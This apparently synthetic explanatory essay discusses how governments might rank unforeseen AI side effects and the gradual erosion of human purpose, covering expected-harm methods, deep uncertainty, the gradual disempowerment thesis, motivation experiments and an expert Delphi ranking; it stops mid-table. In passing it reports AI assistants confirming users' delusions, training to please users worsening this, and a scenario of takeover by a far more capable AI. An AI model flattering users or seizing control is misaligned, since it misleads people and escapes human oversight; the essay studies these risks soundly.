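# Ranking diffuse and unforeseen AI harms when their probabilities are unknown

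## What is being ranked, and why is it hard?

Risk ranking orders possible harms by how much they matter. Governments use it to decide how to spend a limited safety budget, and it works best for harms with a long record, such as road accidents or food poisoning. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause at least two kinds of harm that have no such record: side effects that nobody has thought of yet, and a slow loss of the roles and skills that give people something meaningful to do.

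Suppose a ministry must divide one budget between unforeseen AI harms and diffuse ones. For the first, it could keep money and staff in reserve to deal with unexpected trouble when AI causes it. For the second, it could spend now on protecting human roles in work and schooling, for instance by subsidising apprenticeships that firms would otherwise drop in favour of software, or by paying for enough teachers to mark essays themselves. It cannot afford both in full, and it cannot wait for a reliable forecast before choosing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that sound public governance cannot depend on one prediction of technical progress through 2030.

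### The two harms

An *unforeseen side effect* is an unintended harm of AI that nobody had listed as a possibility at the time of the decision. Suppose a hospital buys software to fill every gap in its appointment book. Nurses had been using those gaps to tell each other about their patients, so mistakes rise. The buyers had considered data leaks and wrong bookings, but not the loss of these conversations. An example like this can only come from hindsight or invention, because writing a harm down in advance puts it on the list. A harm can also be unintended but foreseen. A firm that automates its call centre may not want its staff to end up unemployed, but it expects some of them to, so that harm is already on its list.

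*Erosion of human purpose* is a gradual loss of the roles, skills and shared practices that give people reasons to act and a sense that their actions matter. For example, a retired teacher writes letters to the council for her neighbours until they get an AI assistant and stop asking. Their letters may well improve, and no neighbour has wronged her, but she has lost a role among them. The worry is that the same thing could happen across jobs, culture and everyday decisions until few such roles remain.

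This erosion is a *diffuse harm*, a harm spread thinly over many people or years, with no single victim, event or culprit. An unforeseen side effect may be diffuse or sudden. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a similar harm that builds up through repeated use of AI, although each use looks acceptable. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is kind and plausible, but over many sessions the person may find it harder to consider any other view. They offer this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it happens with every system.

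They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. First, it lacks salience, because a slow change in someone's confidence leaves no trace as clear as a dangerous answer, which an inspector can copy and study. Second, attribution is difficult, since a lonely person who talks to an assistant all evening may be lonely because of the assistant, or may have turned to it because they were lonely. Third, measurement requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a length of observation, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

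Li and colleagues conclude that a harm's low visibility does not establish that it is insignificant. Diffuse harms therefore should not be ranked last merely because they are hard to see, though this gives no reason to rank them first, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also point out that a change in a user need not be harmful. For example, studies of AI companions report short-term reductions in loneliness.

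Knight (1921) argues in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that, other things equal, it is better for a hundred people to lose a thousand dollars each than for one person to lose a hundred thousand. This is hard to dispute for money, since most people can absorb a small loss and few can absorb a ruinous one. Whether it also holds for a loss of purpose depends on whether one person's loss affects the others. A choir that loses one singer in twenty carries on, but if every choir in the country loses half its singers, there may be no choirs left to join, and people who still want to sing lose something too. So we can't judge the total size of a diffuse harm from how little each person loses at first.

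The two categories can overlap, because one depends on what people anticipated and the other on what they lose. The retired teacher's case could belong to both. A council that adopts AI to answer letters faster may never think about the people who used to write them, and her loss is then an unforeseen side effect. Once a researcher or a neighbour describes it, other councils can add it to their lists, and for them the same loss is a foreseeable part of the erosion of purpose.

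*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a standard reference in risk analysis, tells of some people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether reaching into the box was risky, he would have said no, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer. The line between the two harms therefore moves as the ministry learns more, and the ministry should draw it based on what it knows on the date of its decision. Otherwise it may count one harm twice.

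### Ranking by expected harm

The usual way to rank risks is by *expected harm*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risks, defines risk in just this way, as the probability that an AI system fails or that someone exploits it, times the expected impact. The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is looser and calls risk a "combination" of probability and severity. With invented figures for two harms over one year, the calculation takes two lines:

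- Faulty triage software: 0.10 × 200 injuries = 20 expected injuries
- AI-caused power failure: 0.01 × 5,000 injuries = 50 expected injuries

The power failure ranks higher although it is ten times less likely.

To compare choices as well as harms, analysts use *states of the world*. Each state is one full description of how things might turn out, independent of which option the ministry picks. If p(s) is the probability of state s, and x(a, s) is the harm in that state when the ministry picks option a, then the expected harm of option a is the sum of p(s) × x(a, s) over all states. The option with the lowest sum is best, once the analyst has counted each option's costs and benefits on the same scale.

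Kaplan and Garrick disliked reducing risk to a single product of probability and damage. A coin-flip chance of 100 injuries comes to 50, the same as the power failure above, but few people would treat the two as the same. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as a whole set of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its damage. The triplets can be used to draw a curve that keeps the information lost in the product. One orders the scenarios by damage, adds up the probabilities starting from the worst, and plots the chance of at least each amount of damage.

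It does not, however, ask for less. A risk analysis of either kind must answer the three questions that Kaplan and Garrick set out, namely what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. To turn the answers into a ranking by expected harm, an analyst needs three things:

1. a complete list of outcomes,
2. a probability for each outcome,
3. one scale of badness on which to compare them.

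European meat inspection more or less meets these needs. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) describes how inspectors judge the risk to public health by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*. The dangers are familiar, laboratories can test for them, and the bad outcome is illness. Fry objects that AI regulation has borrowed the same vocabulary for harms that do not fit it.

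Ranking requires a single scale of harm, which is easy to overlook because Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several types of damage at once, such as loss of life and loss of property. Their curve then becomes a surface, which does not by itself produce a ranking. If one programme would leave more deaths and the other more ruined businesses, somebody has to decide how many ruined businesses are as bad as one death. Some governments try to fix such rates in advance with severity scales.

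### Deep uncertainty

Most later work on this problem starts from Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used *risk* for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation or from statistics, and *uncertainty* for cases where it is not. An insurer, for example, knows roughly how many houses out of ten thousand will burn down, even though it can't predict which ones. Uncertainty in Knight's sense usually arises because a situation is too unusual to group with similar instances. The spread of AI through a whole society looks like such a situation, since there is no large group of earlier societies that went through it.

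*Deep uncertainty* is a wider idea. It exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. The paper *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* includes in its definition disagreement about which outcomes matter and how much each should count. Deep uncertainty is therefore partly social, since a ministry can face it when two experts are each sure of their own numbers but disagree with each other.

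Researchers in this field usually grade uncertainty in levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. Schemes differ in how many steps they count, and a common one has four, with the last split in two:

| Level | What the parties can say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome is nearly sure, and small checks are enough | Rubbish collection next week |
| 2 | Several outcomes are possible, with usable probabilities | Which supermarket queue moves fastest |
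| 3 | A few futures are plausible, without probabilities | Keeping an umbrella in the car |
| 4a | Many futures are plausible, and the causal model is in doubt | The climate of one region decades ahead |
| 4b | Something may happen, but nobody can say what | A shock that nothing in the past pointed to |

Deep uncertainty means level 4. The levels apply separately to the outside world, the model of cause and effect, the outcomes, and the weights people put on those outcomes, so one problem can be at level 2 in one respect and level 4 in another.

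Unforeseen side effects (4b) have no line in the table because nobody has thought of them, so an analyst can't assign them a probability or severity, even by guessing. Fry makes a similar point about some AI systems, arguing that it makes little sense to call their effects "risks" when both the harm and its probability are unknown. An analyst can add a catch-all line for everything else, but can't describe what it contains. Legal definitions have the same gap. In the AI Act's definition of "systemic risk", the part about negative effects covers those that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a harm that no reasonable person could have foreseen comes under it only after it has begun.

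The table lists erosion of human purpose, which people have described at length and a ministry can write down today. It has no agreed probability, partly because, as Knight explained, there is no group of past cases to estimate from. Li and colleagues raise a further problem of attribution, which is that observers may disagree about whether AI is the cause even while the erosion is under way. New data will therefore settle less than one would hope. The harm also fits poorly into a reporting system built around events. In the European Commission's text of the Act, a "serious incident" requires an incident or malfunction that leads to something like a death or damage to property, so the term doesn't cover a street where people no longer ask the retired teacher for help.

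The erosion of purpose also cannot be ranked on a single scale. Some people would call a life with less necessary work a liberation and others a serious loss, and the ministry cannot use measurement to decide which view to follow. Other harms raise the same difficulty. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, a research project on the Act, notes that the word "risk" implies a quantity, while the Act also applies it to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement. Fry, drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, gives the older example of weighing biodiversity loss against poverty.

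This can greatly change where a harm ranks, as estimates from two hypothetical advisers show when compared with the invented figures above. One adviser puts the chance of serious erosion at 5 per cent and thinks it as bad as 200 injuries, which gives an expected harm of 10 and places it below the triage software. The other puts the chance at 50 per cent and thinks it as bad as 100,000 injuries, which gives 50,000 and places it far above the power failure. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake, so the calculation doesn't settle the ministry's question.

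Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, will object that probabilities can still be assigned when data are lacking. Kaplan and Garrick took this view. In their account, saying that an event has probability 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Anyone can have that degree of confidence about an event that will happen only once, and they thought a lack of data was exactly when one has to use probability. Knight himself conceded that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person facing a single isolated case.

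The objection is strong for a single decision-maker, because a minister can always express her own confidence as a probability. It is weaker for a ministry, which has to defend its ranking to people who hold different probabilities and values. It is weakest for unforeseen side effects, because the minister can say how likely she thinks a surprise is, but not how bad it would be or what would prevent it.

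### Ranking harms and ranking responses

The ranking so far orders *harms* by their gravity. The ministry has to rank *responses*, that is, decide what to do first, and the two orders can differ. Kaplan and Garrick pictured risk as a hazard divided by the safeguards against it. Crossing the ocean is much riskier in a rowboat than on the Queen Elizabeth, though the ocean is the same hazard in both cases. A budget buys safeguards, which are cheap for some hazards and expensive for others.

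In the earlier example, the triage software has 20 expected injuries and the power failure has 50. If one million euros were spent on the power grid, the chance of failure would fall from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent, preventing 2 expected injuries. Spending the same money on a second check of triage decisions would halve the chance of error and prevent 10. The triage software should therefore come first, even though the power failure is the graver harm. To allow for differences in how much each risk can be reduced, the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks for ratings of the same risks twice, once with no new AI-specific measures and once with pragmatic ones in place.

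The ministry's two programmes also work at different stages. A reserve limits the damage after a surprise has appeared but doesn't make surprises rarer, so its value depends on how quickly somebody notices them. Protecting roles works earlier, by keeping people in practice before the skills and habits are gone. To compare the two, the ministry would have to estimate how much damage each would avert per euro, without a list of the possible harms, their probabilities or a scale for measuring them.

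They do not always inherit them in full, though. If subsidised apprenticeships proved worth the money for the trained workers alone, the ministry could support them without settling how bad a loss of purpose would be. A reserve that could also be used in floods or epidemics would have value that does not depend entirely on guesses about AI.

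## How could AI wear away human purpose?

A ministry that subsidises apprenticeships to protect human roles assumes that AI could remove those roles and that people would be worse off without them, but neither is certain. Machinery ended most farm jobs in rich countries, and the farmhands' grandchildren found other work. The most developed argument that AI will be different is *gradual disempowerment*, the thesis that people may lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year.

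### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people to run. An employer needs workers, a broadcaster needs viewers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit control that comes from this reliance. If a mayor decides to close every playground in town, voters can remove her at the next election. Before that, she needs clerks to draw up the order and workers to carry it out. Many of them have children and may delay, so she has to consider their wishes even in a year without elections.

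Institutions also look after people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and very ill children, which seems to count against the thesis that institutions look after people because they need them. Defenders of the thesis can answer that these people have relatives and sympathisers whose work and votes do matter. Slave plantations are a harder case, because their owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and still treated them terribly. Being needed evidently protects people only if they can refuse, so laws, courts and unions must provide much of the protection. If those could survive in an economy that used little human labour, people would lose less than the thesis implies. Nobody can check this yet because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, no society has ever been without the implicit control that people have through being needed.

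Kulveit and colleagues next argue that AI removes the need for people. In the economy, it replaces labour, and with it the wages that let consumers influence what is produced. In culture, AI-generated songs and articles compete with human ones for attention. In the state, automated offices could collect taxes and enforce laws without the clerks who might have delayed a foolish order. The paper adds that AI may follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. For example, an editor at a news site that earns more from angry readers may sometimes refuse to print the nastiest headline, while software that picks headlines by expected clicks would print it every time.

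Economists will object that people can keep working even if AI does every job better. Under the principle of comparative advantage, employers gain by leaving people the tasks in which AI's lead is smallest, as long as computing power is scarce. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from surgery. But the principle does not guarantee him a living wage, because she will buy software instead if it can do a day's typing for less than his food costs.

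Some people will also keep preferring a human childminder or priest, which could preserve many roles. It would do less to preserve workers' influence, because a strike by priests or football coaches would not interrupt essential services such as electricity.

The thesis then holds that losses in one area cause losses in the others. Suppose a large employer replaces most of its staff with software. It can spend some of the savings lobbying for lower taxes on software, which would encourage other firms to replace their staff too, and the trade union that would have opposed the change has lost its members. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar effects through culture, because economic power shapes the stories people hear, and those stories affect how they vote and spend.

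These systems often restrain each other, as when governments break up monopolies or journalists expose corrupt ministers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such restraint requires people to keep power in at least one area, while AI could weaken their power in every area at once. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the feedback in their account is one-sided, since every loop makes the danger worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, disagree about what it means, and organise.

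People may react to AI early, because they act on what they believe. Customers who wrongly think that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a widespread expectation that AI is about to transform society could cause an upheaval before the technology is capable of causing one. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". It is a good objection to any forecast in which society declines without resistance. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička argues only that the future could branch, reverse or jump in ways that scenarios of smooth change leave out.

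The last claim is that the loss may be effectively irreversible. In the past, workers won concessions by striking, but a strike has little force against an employer who doesn't need them. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. A country can refuse a technology, but it may then lose trade and military strength to countries that adopt it. This competition makes turning back difficult rather than impossible, which is why the claim needs the qualifier "effectively". The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the thesis and knows of no good proposed solution, though that may be partly because few people have looked for one.

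The first two claims describe a mechanism that already operates on a small scale whenever a firm automates a job. The other two are forecasts about whole societies and have much less support.

### Influence, skill and meaning

People could lose influence without losing their sense of purpose. Most medieval peasants had no say over their rulers, but the harvest depended on them and they knew it. Discussions of AI often treat the loss of influence, the loss of skill and autonomy, and the loss of meaning as one problem, although each can happen without the others.

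In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do a wide range of human tasks, acting in everybody's best interests. People let it decide what they eat, whom they date and what work they do, because it decides better than they can. Without practice, they lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and care for each other. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them in their own interest, but with the whole human race under guardianship.

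The argument has four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing it.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it is illogical to decide for oneself and get worse results.
4. Institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones.

The first and third points are hard to reconcile. If no reward can make up for lost autonomy, then a person who decides for herself and gets a worse result is being logical. Krook could instead explain the loss by saying that people give up liberty for convenience even when they shouldn't. That is plausible, but then the loss comes from habit, and people can sometimes change their habits.

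*Ikigai risk*, named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, is the risk that people lose their sense of meaning because of AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, take the idea from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In this scenario people are safe and materially comfortable, but AI outperforms them at art, research and everything else that used to give their lives meaning.

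Being outperformed by AI probably isn't enough to wear away human purpose. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and millions of people still play chess. Amateur pianists have always known that better pianists exist. Not being needed is a more serious problem. The retired teacher whose neighbours stopped asking for letters can keep writing for pleasure, but her writing is no longer useful to them. Grey and Segerie mention artificial constraints that would keep people relevant, and wonder whether meaning preserved in this way would satisfy anyone. If the council banned her neighbours from using their AI assistant so that she had something to do, she probably wouldn't find the work satisfying.

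Each loss can occur alone:

| Loss | A case without the other two |
|---|---|
| Influence | The people of a town keep their trades, choirs and families, but software decides what gets built there and no vote can change it |
| Skill and autonomy | A nurse lets an assistant choose her meals, clothes and holidays until she finds it hard to choose unaided, but she still votes and her patients still need her |
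| Meaning | The retired teacher votes, runs her own life and writes as well as ever, but nobody needs her letters |

Losing a skill can be harmless. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of sailors who forget how to navigate by the stars once they have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on those values.

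The erosion of human purpose covers the loss of meaning and some losses of skill. Losing influence can contribute to it, since people without influence can't easily protect the roles they care about. Evidence that one of these losses is happening is therefore weak evidence that the others are too.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some writers count gradual disempowerment as an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. On the *decisive* view, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a takeover by an AI far more capable than people. On the *accumulative* view, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this gradual weakening to climate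 change, where each emission seems minor but the total does great damage.

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake content has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and surveillance has weakened trust in government. Automation has also eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country in this condition might fail to cope with a shock it would once have survived, such as an attack on its power grid. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is.

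Jedlička includes her in his complaint about one-sided feedback, but she allows for temporary recoveries. In her account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments react with more of it, so the resistance ends up making things worse. A critic who expects protest to slow the decline would have to explain why it would work better than it does in her account.

Kasirzadeh's path ends in collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that could keep running smoothly without serving its people. People could lose their purpose on either path, or in a stable, prosperous country that faces no existential risk. If the ministry wants to protect roles partly because a demoralised society copes badly with shocks, it should count that benefit only once, under either the erosion of purpose or collapse.

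### Experiments on motivation

Researchers have begun to test how AI assistance affects people's motivation over short periods. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in all. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some participants used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second one alone, and the researchers compared them with people who worked without AI.

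Dataconomy (2025) reports that AI improved study participants' work on a first task, but the improvement did not carry over to a second task done without AI. Once the AI was gone, participants felt more in control but enjoyed the work less. Fortune (2025) reports that intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, fell by 11 per cent and boredom rose by 20 per cent.

These results only partly fit the worry about purpose, because the participants' growing sense of control is evidence against it. The boredom may also be a brief contrast effect, as when ordinary walking feels slow just after a moving walkway, rather than a loss of interest in the work. And the participants were doing set tasks in an online study, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how people feel about work that they chose and that others depend on.

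Another experiment is closer to Krook's concern about skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. A randomly chosen 191 had an AI assistant and could type "answer?" to get a solution, while the other 163 worked alone. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the same three new problems. People who had lost the assistant did worse and gave up more readily. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem was a reasonable sign that someone didn't want to try.

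The people who worked alone had also just practised fractions, while many of the others had asked the AI for answers. Part of the gap may therefore come from lack of practice, which a few more problems could fix. Some participants may also have been annoyed to lose their help halfway through. The experiment is good evidence that AI assistance can reduce effort for a short while, but it didn't test how people would do after a year of using an assistant every day.

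Other research finds that AI can increase motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites systematic reviews and experiments in which university students became more motivated with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional methods. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement among employees, partly because they found their work more meaningful and had more confidence in their creativity. Enthusiasm for new tools often fades, so these gains may be as temporary as the boredom that Wu and colleagues measured.

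AI's effect on people's sense of purpose may depend on what it leaves them to do. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* discusses studies of several ways of dividing work between people and AI, in which employees found their jobs more meaningful when they worked directly with the AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive part in the early stages of creative work can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of the result. Stronger writers may be affected more, presumably because they had more to contribute.

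*Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, similarly concludes that the effect on motivation depends on whether workers experience AI as a help, a threat to their jobs or a way of watching them. A junior lawyer who argues with an AI about how to build a case may enjoy her work more than before. If her firm has her check the AI's finished drafts for typing errors all day, she will probably enjoy it less, even though the software is the same. A ministry that wants to protect purpose could therefore try to influence how firms divide work between people and AI, as well as how many people they employ.

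### What people hand over in conversation

The largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain wrote the paper while at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their co-authors Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers study what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

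A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The ratings covered three things that could happen in a conversation:

- the user could form distorted beliefs, for instance because the AI confirms a delusion,
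- the user could leave moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person,
- the user could leave personal decisions or actions to the AI, such as what to write to that partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases were far more common on personal subjects than on technical ones. They appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 per cent of those about software development.

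Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that this harm had occurred, and found them for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent. In some of these conversations, users had sent a partner or relative messages that the AI had written and then regretted it, feeling that the words weren't theirs. The researchers think the true figures are higher, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

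In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This rise is hard to interpret because the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed during the year. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its AI to please people in the moment could make the problem worse.

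Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate could distort their count. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that could be true even if the model often rated moderate cases as severe, which would make the count badly wrong. There is also no comparison with life without AI. Someone who asks Claude what to text her boyfriend might otherwise have asked a friend and got worse advice. Most importantly, a single conversation doesn't show whether a person's life has gained or lost purpose. A man who asks an AI to write his wedding speech may be giving up something important, or he may be saving time for other parts of the wedding.

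### Culture and sameness

Shared practices could also suffer if AI makes what people produce more alike. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model and some without. On average, readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, particularly when the writer was less creative. The AI-assisted stories were also more alike, so AI helped individual writers but reduced the variety available to readers.

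Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found a similar effect across cultures in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They had 118 people from India and the United States write about cultural subjects with and without AI suggestions. With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards American styles. The Americans also saved more time, which suggests the model already fitted their habits better.

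Both experiments used short tasks, and a culture has other sources of variety, such as families and places of worship. The effect also depends on how people use AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* recommends that organisations keep people substantially involved, or train and prompt AI systems to produce more diverse results.

Sameness does not necessarily lead to a loss of purpose. If a thousand grandmothers use AI to write down how they met their husbands, the stories may sound alike, but every family will still want its own. However, if a local newspaper prints readers' poems and they all begin to sound the same, the editor may stop printing them, and the people who wrote without AI will lose their readers too.

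### Whether small effects add up

None of these AI studies follows the same people, let alone a society, long enough to observe an erosion of purpose. The effects could fade as people get used to AI or move on to things it can't do for them. They could also grow, as choirs close once too many singers have left. To find out which, researchers would have to follow similar towns for years while AI spread through some before others, which is getting harder because fewer towns are without AI.

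Long-term evidence has to come from people who lost their roles for reasons other than AI. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), the classic study, describes an Austrian village after the textile factory that supported it closed. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. People took less part in clubs and politics, and many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day.

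Marienthal was one village during the Depression, and its people had become poor as well as idle. A later and much broader review, *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Paul and Moser, 2009), combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34 per cent of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of those in work. The studies that followed people over time suggested that unemployment causes distress, and that the gap doesn't arise only because distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs.

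Money explains part of this, since Paul and Moser found larger effects in countries with unequal incomes or weak unemployment protection. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a daily structure, contact with others, a shared goal and a place in society. If she was right, replacing every lost wage would still leave much of the harm. But the unemployed people in these studies lived among others who had jobs and expected them to find one, so part of their distress may have been shame. If most people stopped working at about the same time, they might feel less shame, though they would still miss the other things a job had given them.

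Retirement is a useful comparison because retired people don't work either, but nobody blames them for it. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German survey data that followed the same people over several years. It found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. The paper attributes this to a change in what society expects of them, so people who saw themselves as failed workers can come to see themselves as ordinary pensioners.

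This is some of the best evidence that people can live well without paid work, and Grey and Segerie suggest that people might also find new forms of purpose by working with AI. But most pensioners have decades of work behind them, and many have grandchildren or neighbours who rely on them. A nineteen-year-old whom nobody has ever needed would have no such past, and there has not yet been a generation of such people to study.

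## How do experts and governments rank these harms today?

Rankings of AI harms depend heavily on expert judgement because there is so little long-term evidence. Rankings published since 2025 mostly place the erosion of purpose low or divide it among several other risks. None of them ranks unforeseen side effects separately.

### A ranking by 272 experts

The most detailed ranking is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in June 2026. It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. This way they can correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most senior expert.

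The experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272 who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

The team took its list of 24 risks from an earlier review, which had sorted 1,725 documented risks from 74 frameworks. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. For example, an expert might put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". The experts did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic measures against AI risks.

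These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
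| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within the table means little, because only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth. The risks in the full ranking are also rather close together. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, they put every risk between about 5 and 12 per cent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, notes that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks. By that standard most of the list needs urgent action, so a ministry can't use it to decide where to start.

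The probabilities may well be too high. According to the study, specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, although with much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

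The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. If cybersecurity specialists overrated cyberattacks, cyberattacks would rank too high, with no ratings from other fields to lower them. The order would still be informative if all the experts had exaggerated equally.

### Where the erosion of purpose comes in the list

The list has no entry for the erosion of human purpose, but three of its entries cover parts of it:

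- *loss of human agency and autonomy*, in which people hand key decisions to AI and may lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life,
- *economic and cultural devaluation of human effort*, in which AI-made work reduces appreciation for human skills and makes culture more uniform,
- *overreliance and unsafe use*, in which people come to depend on AI emotionally or practically, and social ties weaken.

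None of the three reached the top five for severity, and none stayed above a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe when the experts assumed pragmatic measures would be taken. Inequality and unemployment stayed above that level, at 11 per cent, so the experts were not dismissing slow social harms in general.

Overreliance ranked only 20th for severity, but it ranked eighth when the Delphi study asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first in that vote, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 per cent.

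The authors suggest two explanations for the gap. Experts may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks came to mind easily, or they may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The wording of the questions could also have contributed, because an expert may be very concerned about a moderate but almost certain harm, while the severity ratings give most weight to extreme outcomes. The first explanation could be checked with the study's public data. If the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance chose it as often as everyone else did, that explanation would not account for much of the gap.

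Dividing one worry among three entries also lowers its apparent rank, because a risk's place in such a vote depends partly on how broadly it is defined. Suppose 30 per cent of the experts were most worried about the erosion of purpose, and a third of them chose each entry. Each entry would get 10 per cent, far behind weapons and cyberattacks, although together they would have come first. The single entry for weapons and cyberattacks covers both a lone criminal using a chatbot and a state with autonomous weapons.

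### What the severity scale can measure

A severity scale is a table of levels that treats different kinds of harm as equally grave at each level. The Delphi study's scale has ten columns: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Three of them give an idea of how it works:

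| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
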